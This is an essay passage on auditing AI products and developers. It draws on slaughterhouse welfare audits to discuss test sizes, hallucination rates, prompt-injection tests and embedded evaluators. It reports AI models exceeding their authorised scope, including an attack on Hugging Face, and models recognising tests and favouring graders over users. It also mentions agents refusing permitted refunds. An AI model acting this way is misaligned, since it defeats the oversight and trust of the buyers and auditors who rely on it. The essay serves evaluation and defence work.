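Even a developer that depends on its customers needs to know what they want. To copy the restaurants, AI buyers need something they can count. They can count common failures, such as invented answers, but the failures that would do the most damage are usually too rare or too well hidden to count.

### What made the stunning score work

Six properties made the stunning score useful to buyers:

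- The auditor could see the event.
- The auditor scored each animal yes or no.
- Two auditors usually agreed.
- Failures were common enough to appear among 100 animals.
- Grandin had measured a baseline in 1996.
- Most plants could fix the causes themselves.

An AI agent's actions can be easy to see. If an agent pays a refund, the payment appears in the bank's records, whatever the agent reports. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists one test that works this way. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents carry out office tasks and are scored on what the databases contain at the end. False answers are harder to spot because they look like true ones to anyone who doesn't know the subject. An intention to deceive may not show up in the output at all.

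Yes-or-no scoring works only if people agree on what counts as a yes. In *Animal Welfare Audits for Cattle, Pigs, and Chickens*, Grandin considers a rule well worded when two auditors reach similar results. She cites a European study in which observers agreed well about whether cattle slipped, fell or vocalised. Auditors agree less when they sort animals into many categories, so Grandin recommends no more than five for problems such as lameness.

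Two people would rarely disagree about whether an AI agent sent a file, but they might often disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Testers have thousands of answers to mark, so they often use another language model to mark them. Both that model and the answer key can be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) corrected the answers to 2 questions in a 25-question test and updated the model that marks it. A buyer can cheaply test a scoring rule by having two people separately score the same 200 answers. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

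A baseline is useful only while the test stays the same, and AI tests become less useful as models improve. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions in its knowledge test that had become too easy, along with those it had made public. Most models then scored lower, although they hadn't changed. The stunning score has lasted much longer because the task of shooting cattle hasn't changed. An AI buyer can rebuild its baseline by running older models on the new test, as long as the developer still offers those models.

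The last property is harder to meet for a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, because the firm can change the chatbot's instructions, documents and permissions but not the model.

### How many tests are enough

Passing an audit always depends partly on luck. This table shows how often systems of different quality would pass if the critical limit is 95% and each case is independent of the others:

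| True success rate | Chance of passing with 100 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92% | More than 99% |
| 95% | 62% | 54% |
| 93% | 29% | Less than 1% |
| 90% | 6% | Almost zero |

If the pass mark is 95%, a buyer who tests 100 cases would wrongly reject a system that truly passes 97% of the time in 8% of evaluations, and wrongly accept one that truly passes 93% of the time in 29%. With 1,000 cases, both mistakes become very unlikely. A slaughterhouse auditor who also has to check food safety can't easily watch 1,000 cattle, but software can run 1,000 test cases unattended.

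Rare failures need far more tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task. Its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 tests without a failure, a buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show at the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a million tasks, the buyer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. If the system fails once during testing, the buyer would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

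The rule also works for cattle. Grandin reports that auditors watched more than 6,000 cattle at plants that both McDonald's and Wendy's checked between 2003 and 2005, and none fell. The true rate of falls under those conditions was therefore probably below 1 in 2,000. But a sample without falls doesn't show that falls are equally rare elsewhere. In 2005, 1 of 43 beef plants exceeded the limit on falls, according to *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter*.

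Running 3 million tests on an AI agent is possible but expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the average cost of a task in its main set of tests at $7.76 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and $10.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, 3 million similar tasks would cost roughly $23 million to $30 million, and the buyer would pay again for each new model. Frontier developers could afford this, but few of their customers could.

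Someone also has to grade the results. An automatic grader that raised one false alarm per 1,000 tasks would raise 3,000 over 3 million tasks, and staff would have to investigate each one.

The arithmetic is also valid only if failures occur at random, and attackers search for them deliberately. A model might fail on only one random prompt in 10 million, yet fail nearly every time someone uses wording that an attacker has found and shared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on who tried to find one and for how long, because millions of ordinary prompts can't replace a few skilled people trying to break the system.

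### How often a model guesses

The AI measure most like the stunning score is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Guessing is common, and the rate varies widely between models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that measures this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis now uses a 3,000-question version in its main index and asks the model each question once.

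The guess rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. Its guess rate is 20 ÷ 40 = 50%.

The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' article on Gemini 4 Carbon, and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

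| Model | Effort | Published in 2026 | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 59% |

If a model fails to answer about 1,000 of the 3,000 questions correctly, luck could move its guess rate by about 3 points in either direction. Chance might therefore explain the difference between 55% and 59%, but not the one between 11% and 50%.

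A buyer shouldn't choose a model by this rate alone, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% and be useless. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

A model can also have a higher guess rate than another while making fewer mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Fable's guess rate was still higher, at about 57% compared with 50% for Opus, because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right, and Fable had fewer of those. Most buyers probably care more about the total number of wrong answers, so they should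 set a limit on that too.

Different tests can also use the same name for different things. OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, from its own test, while Artificial Analysis reported 50% for the same model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's figure also changed to 2% and then back to 4.2% within about a day. The company said that most test results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, setup and run. Under a 3% limit, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report doesn't say how many items the test had, so a buyer can't work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

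The Artificial Analysis test measures how well a model answers from memory. A bank's chatbot usually looks up answers in the bank's documents, so it may guess much less, or it may misread the documents, which the test doesn't cover. The test also counts every wrong answer equally, whether it concerns a minor historical date or a drug dose.

### Obeying hidden instructions

An agent that reads e-mails and web pages may come across an attacker's instruction, such as one to send a customer's file to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. A buyer can test for it by planting an instruction in 1,000 documents and counting how often the agent obeys. The tester wrote the instruction and knows what obeying it would look like, so two testers should rarely disagree about the score.

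Developers already study this failure. Anthropic's system card for its November 2026 models has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, which is listed in the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a bank's agent has its own tools and permissions, so the developer's success rate may not apply to it.

A low success rate can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If an instruction works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, a criminal who sends 100 e-mails has a 63% chance that at least one will work. Real attackers may do better by rewording instructions that fail. A useful test would therefore let its attackers reword theirs too, and the buyer would need to replace old attacks that developers have trained their models to resist.

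An agent could get a perfect score by ignoring everything in its e-mails, including a customer's real request for a refund. The test documents should therefore contain legitimate tasks as well as planted instructions, and the buyer should count how many of the legitimate tasks the agent completes.

### Going beyond permission

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, which Forlini describes as models going rogue. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

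The restaurants were looking for this kind of improvement, where a supplier could fix a frequent failure. But the significance of the 0% result depends on how many cases OpenAI ran. With 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, and with 1,000, about 0.3%. OpenAI also designed the test for its own models and knew exactly which behaviour it wanted to remove. A model that has learned to leave other companies' computers alone might still exceed a spending limit or read a colleague's e-mails.

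A buyer can test this better against its own permissions. It could ask an agent that can approve only $500 to refund a customer $800, then see whether the agent asks for help, gives up or splits the payment in two. The score should also count useful work, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. AutomationBench-AA, a test that simulates office software, does this by scoring the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without violating its guardrails.

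### Incidents in everyday use

The most direct measure would be incidents per task in real use, such as wrong payments per million refunds. Real use also provides the large number of tasks that would be expensive to run as tests. If a bank's agent handles 10 million tasks a year, the bank would see a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a year. It would learn of each failure only after it happened, though, which is tolerable for a wrong refund but not for a disaster.

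The count also depends on who notices. Auditors at pig slaughter plants had a similar problem, because they could hear squealing in the stunning room but often couldn't tell which pigs it came from. Scoring the whole room let them track one plant over time but not compare plants, because some had more pigs in the room than others. Similarly, a bank can use customer complaints to see whether its own agent is getting worse, but complaints are less reliable for comparing banks, because another bank's customers may complain more readily.

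Checking a random sample would be more reliable. Suppose staff compare 500 finished tasks a month with the bank's records, and 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong. They would have about a 39% chance of finding an error in the first month and a better than 99% chance within a year.

Some incidents matter even though nobody can turn them into a rate. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Grandin would probably object to both terms, since two auditors could easily disagree about what they mean, but there is no count of catastrophes that could replace them.

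### Why scores expire

An AI safety score can go out of date for thousands of customers on the day a developer updates its model, whereas a slaughterhouse's stunning score goes out of date when a gun wears out or a skilled worker leaves.

Developers update their models frequently. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than ten weeks later. A new version can also be worse on some measures. The guess rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A buyer that audited once a year could spend most of the year using models it had never tested.

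A model's settings can affect its results as much as its version does. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time at high effort and 4% at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of tools but 63% with the standard set, according to Forlini.

A hosting company can also change how a model performs without changing the model's name. Artificial Analysis compared 103 online services that run open-weight models with its own copies of the same models, and 24 of the services scored lower by more than chance could explain. One service running GLM-5.3 cut off answers at a certain length, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 63.6% to 7.6%. Other services garbled the instructions that models send to software tools. These tests measured ability, but garbled instructions are also a safety concern for a bank whose agent makes payments.

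A model's work might change even if the model stays the same. For example, a bank that tests an agent on refunds and later lets it approve loans has no score for approving loans.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that a finding expire automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as a developer's safety culture, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly.

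A buyer's contract could limit the score to a named version with named settings, tools and tasks, and require the supplier to announce any change early enough for the buyer to test it. Waiting for tests could delay urgent security fixes, so the contract might let the supplier install those first and run the tests afterwards.

### What a proof can certify

For some software, a buyer can get a machine-checked proof as well as a sample of test results. Such a proof is a mathematical argument precise enough for a computer to check every step. It can show that a program will not do a particular thing on any input that meets the stated assumptions, including inputs no tester would think of.

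AI is making such proofs quicker to write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers, into a form a computer can check.

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. "The agent treats customers honestly" can't be made exact enough, so a proof can't certify a model's general conduct. It can certify that the payment software around the model follows a precisely defined rule, such as never sending more than $500 without an employee's approval. This limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but the agent could still send a thousand wrong refunds of $499 each unless the proof also covers a limit on the daily total.

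### An audit a buyer could run now

The table sketches a hypothetical audit for a bank buying an agent to answer customers' questions and pay refunds. The limits are invented.

| Measure | What the auditor counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Questions that the agent answers falsely, including some that the bank's documents don't cover | At most 2% |
| Needless refusals | Answerable questions and permitted refunds that the agent turns down | At most 5% |
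| Hidden instructions | Documents with a planted instruction that the agent obeys | At most 1% |
| Unauthorised actions | Tasks in which the records show an action outside the agent's permissions | At most 1% |
| False reports | Tasks in which the agent's account of what it did contradicts the records | At most 1% |

The product must pass all five measures. Without the measure for needless refusals, a supplier could pass the other four with an agent that does almost nothing.

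As in the restaurant audits, some acts would fail the product whatever its other scores:

- The agent sends a customer's private data to an outsider.
- The agent pays money to an account that a planted instruction named.
- The agent carries on after an employee tells it to stop.
- The agent changes or deletes its own logs.
- The supplier submits a different version from the one it sells.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, already has a rule like this. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

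To set real limits, the bank would first run the audit on every product it is considering. It could then follow Grandin's advice and start at about the level the best quarter of those products reach. It should also give its own staff the same questions and refund requests. If employees get 4% of the answers wrong, the bank may not want to reject an agent that gets 3% wrong.

With 1,000 cases for each measure and a limit of 1%, a product with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 1% of the time. Five separate sets of 1,000 cases would cost about $50,000 at $10 a case. Ordinary refund cases would probably cost less to run than Artificial Analysis' difficult tasks, but the bank would also have to pay people to write the cases and check the marking.

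The bank should keep its audit cases private and replace some of them before each audit. It should repeat the audit whenever the model or its settings change, and check a random sample of real tasks every month.

Five measures can be enough for a product this complicated because each one, like the stunning score, can reveal problems with many different causes. A high rate of wrong answers could come from outdated documents, a badly chosen setting or a weaker model. The bank can tell the supplier to fix the problem without knowing the cause.

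The audit would miss several serious risks, including misuse of the same model by strangers, dangerous models that the developer uses only internally, and a hidden fault that hits hundreds of banks at once.

The audit could also be misleading if the model recognised it as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's checks linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

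Finally, 1,000 cases are too few to rule out failures that would be rare in a test but common in use. An agent that took no unauthorised actions in the audit could still take one about every 330 tasks. At that rate, an agent handling 10 million tasks a year for a bank would take about 30,000 unauthorised actions a year.

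## Who can audit AI developers, and can the audits be gamed?

A bank can learn about an agent it is buying by testing it on the bank's own questions and refunds, but it can't see the models the developer uses only internally or how the developer trained the one it sells. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Auditors have to work inside the developer to find such problems.

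*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes giving auditors access to a developer's confidential information so they can check its safety claims and publish conclusions that buyers, insurers and governments could rely on.

### Four levels of audit

Under the proposal, every audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, showing how much confidence it deserves. At the lower two levels, auditors assume the developer is honest and look mainly for mistakes. At the higher two, they also look for deception.

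| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of the main systems, training records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
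| 3: high | Several years | Every model, system and relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says it tested a model for help with cyberattacks before releasing it. A level 1 auditor would spend a few weeks trying to get such help from the model and would read the developer's account of its own tests. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of those tests, ask staff how they decided to release the model, and check that customers are using that same model. A level 3 auditor would have watched the training and the release decision as they happened. A level 4 auditor would assume the developer might be hiding a second model.

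Brundage and his co-authors recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced developers. They considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026.

The top two levels, 3 and 4, aren't feasible yet, mainly because auditors can't prove what a developer's computers have been doing. To rule out a secret training run, they would have to account for the developer's computing power, which is technically difficult. Level 3 would need cryptographic records of how each model was made, and level 4 would also need ways to verify the chips themselves. Tools that let an outsider test a model without being able to copy it are immature too. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. By the proposal's estimate, level 3 might be ready in early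 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who examines only one system can miss risks elsewhere. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

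### Who pays the auditor

A frontier developer could easily afford a level 2 audit. It is harder to find auditors who know enough about frontier models and don't depend on the few companies that make them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that an auditor's payment should never depend on the audit's result. It considers this insufficient, because an auditor may still go easy on a developer to win more work or keep its access. In other industries, an auditor that gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client may no longer count as independent. A specialised AI auditor could easily exceed that because there are so few frontier developers. The proposal calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at level 3 it would require someone other than the developer to pay.

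It also recommends that governments require these audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Buyers struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims. The careful one has higher costs, so it may lose the contract. A credible audit would let buyers see the difference, and one audit could serve thousands of them. This is a good argument for auditing, but the proposal doesn't show how much business an unaudited developer would lose. Several of its co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would probably benefit from the requirement.

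### The auditors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says it can't publish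 everything itself because some of the information would help criminals or is commercially sensitive.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

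Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, there were only five redactions, and METR thought publishing the missing passages wouldn't have helped the public much. A developer with the right to make narrow redactions can therefore remove a few sentences from one report and most of the important evidence from another, depending on how commercially sensitive the subject is.

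OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations to work inside the company:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people there for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for scoring well.
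- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer.

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond what the two sides agreed. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's rules include a waiting period before publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the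 access Altman had promised.

Transluce has some protections. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

METR's work at Anthropic resembles a level 2 audit in its length and access, but it covered only one question. Transluce's pilot is closer to level 1. Neither gives the auditor the right to examine anything it likes, as level 3 would require.

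Developers and the US government seem to have pushed for these arrangements more than buyers have. Anthropic cites its September commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### What a buyer can learn from this work

METR and Apollo Research mostly study whether a developer can keep control of its models. A bank won't learn from their work whether its chatbot gives customers the right answers, and it won't get a score that it could compare with a critical limit.

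The bank can learn whether an informed critic finds a developer's safety claims well supported. METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey of how people used Anthropic's models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. Few buyers could have found that weakness themselves, because the report relied heavily on evidence that METR noted was not public.

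Audit findings can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered models from 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the review came out. The review could still help a buyer judge the company's habits, but it couldn't certify the new model.

Audits are also difficult because developers rarely make claims precise enough to test. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that outsiders should first gather much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, because current claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo Research is more optimistic about testing claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes an assessment built around them, and Apollo's work at OpenAI will examine four claims, including that training did not reward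 models for working against their developers. If this succeeds, a buyer could learn which of the four claims held up, which it could not do with a claim as vague as "Our models are safe."

A large buyer might ask to see the redacted evidence in confidence. But Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other AI developers, and three of Anthropic's most powerful customers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI. Anthropic may therefore be least willing to show the evidence to the buyers with the most power to demand it.

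For now, a buyer could set conditions on the audit process instead of the audit's result. It could require the developer to allow a level 2 audit every year and to answer each finding in writing within 60 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A contract could likewise treat such a refusal as a failed audit.

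### How a developer could game an audit

One way to game an audit is to train the model on the test. There is good evidence that this has happened with ability tests, though not always deliberately. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school maths problems to match those in GSM8K, a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little difference.

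Gaming is harder to detect in safety tests. Cotra notes that developers publish scores on many of them, but outsiders often can't tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass. Preparing for a test can be useful. Slaughter plants repaired their stun guns because auditors counted missed shots, and the repairs also helped cattle on days without an audit. Preparation becomes gaming when the improvement disappears once the questions change.

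Auditors can detect when a model has been trained on test questions by writing new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did, and keeping them private. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that developers promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them. An auditor can hide a distinctive piece of text among the questions and later check whether the model has learned it.

A developer could also submit one version and sell another. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It reached second place, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and released a different version to the public. Meta had called the entry experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena ranks models by popularity rather than safety, but the same switch would work in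 a safety audit if nobody compared the audited version with the one sold.

Even if the developer and auditor are honest, an audit of the developer's best-known model can give buyers a false impression of the others. The developer may run dozens of versions at once, including early releases for partners and models adapted for particular customers.

A developer could choose a lenient auditor, and the present arrangements contain conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no and argues that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. These conflicts don't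 show that either company chose an auditor because it was lenient.

METR's record makes leniency look less likely. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and it took no payment for the work it published in November, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It also has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission for access, and outsiders can't tell whether that made its criticism milder.

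Narrowing an audit's scope is easier to document because the auditors disclose the limits. OpenAI won't let Transluce publish results about internal-only models, so Transluce's readers won't get findings about some of the models that buyers can't test themselves. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover only one training run. Security and the assessors' limited time are among the ordinary reasons to start small. But a salesperson could later tell a bank that outside experts have assessed OpenAI's models, without mentioning the limits on what those experts could publish.

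A developer can also shape the standard, most simply by writing its own. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

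METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold and then judges a close result has a conflict of interest, though this case doesn't show that Anthropic chose a convenient threshold. Readers would have known less about this result if METR hadn't seen the private report.

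### Models that respond to being graded

Unlike a stun gun, an AI model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, even if everyone at the developer is honest.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, because its training rewards whatever earns a good score.

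In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, then taught each version that its grader favors one thing and its users or developers want another. For example, a model might learn that the grader favors long answers when the user has asked for a short one. The length of its answer then shows whether it is trying to satisfy the grader or the user.

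The later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the joint work as showing that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership, as reinforcement learning continues.

A model that has learned to work out what a grader wants and supply it could do the same with an auditor. It might score perfectly on an honesty test because it recognised the test. The score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks that nobody is grading it, or that its grader only cares whether the task looks finished.

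The researchers studied one run of one model and had to teach it the conflicting beliefs. A developer's safety training might reduce the tendency or teach the model to hide it better, and this experiment can't show which.

Researchers have also found that models often recognise tests and that this can change what they do. Anthropic's own checks linked many of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in the company's audits to such awareness, and Apollo Research reports finding, in its work with OpenAI, that awareness of testing and oversight affects models' behaviour. A model may also suspect a test and do what it would have done anyway, so auditors need to compare its behaviour with and without the clues that reveal the test.

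Auditors inside a developer can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. Transluce will be able to read this reasoning in full at OpenAI. The method depends on the model writing down what influences it, so Apollo Research plans to examine whether a model's reasoning about working against its developers would be detectable at all.

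### Making the audits harder to game

Random checks on real work are the best defence against a model that behaves well only in tests. Suppose a bank's agent takes 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 audit cases, and staff find 10 in a random sample of 1,000 real tasks. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The real tasks may be harder, so the bank should rerun some of them as tests before it accuses anyone of gaming the audit.

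The bank could also hide tests among real tasks, as shops do with mystery shoppers. An invented customer might request a refund above the agent's limit through the usual forms and payment system, with any money going to an account the bank controls. A model that misbehaves only when it can rule out a test would then have fewer chances to do so.

Buyers can't do this with models they never use, so auditors inside the developer would have to take random samples of those models' internal work. METR will be able to do part of this at OpenAI, because its access includes records from training and from the company's own monitoring for misbehaviour.

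A good way for a buyer to detect that a developer has switched models after the audit is to send the same few hundred private prompts to the audited model and to the one it is paying for, then compare the patterns in the answers. Level 2 audits would include such a check. If the developer legitimately updates the model every few weeks, the check won't work unless the auditor tests each update too.

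Re-checks are less effective against a model that recognises tests. In Gujarat, engineers who measured a chimney again could find out what it actually emitted. If a second AI auditor repeats the first one's tests, the model may recognise them again, in which case both auditors will reach the same wrong answer. The second auditor should use different methods, and the buyer or an independent body should choose which findings it checks.

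Auditors would have less reason to be lenient if a group of banks chose and paid them together, because the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient firm. Each bank would still be tempted to let the others pay, but buyers could avoid this by requiring the developer to pay into a fund it doesn't control and having the fund's managers choose the auditor. Gujarat's experiment used a similar central fund. With such a fund, the auditor's pay would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, but its access still would unless the contract guaranteed it.

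Published evidence lets people judge the auditor as well as the developer. Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argues that developers would find it much harder to get away with using a friendly evaluator if evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods. Redactions weaken this check. METR partly made up for them in November by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

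Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, and auditors can leak it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer has kept from its auditors. At Hallmark, two outside audits missed the abuse, and the evidence came from someone who worked in the pens. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for employees and, at level 4, rewards for people who report stolen models or computing power that the developer hasn't accounted for. A reward would have to be large to tempt an employee with valuable shares in the company.

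OpenAI's current rules make it harder for assessors to use what employees say. According to the Apollo Research statement that Mowshowitz quotes, assessors can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer told an assessor that managers had asked staff to tidy up before the visit, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Unless Apollo Research found other proof, it could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

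## Is AI regulation slower than purchasing?

Assessors working inside OpenAI see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. By contrast, the EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU AI Act for the European Commission, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from a developer, test its models and fine it for refusing. But these powers took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the act in April 2021.

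### Four dates for each rule

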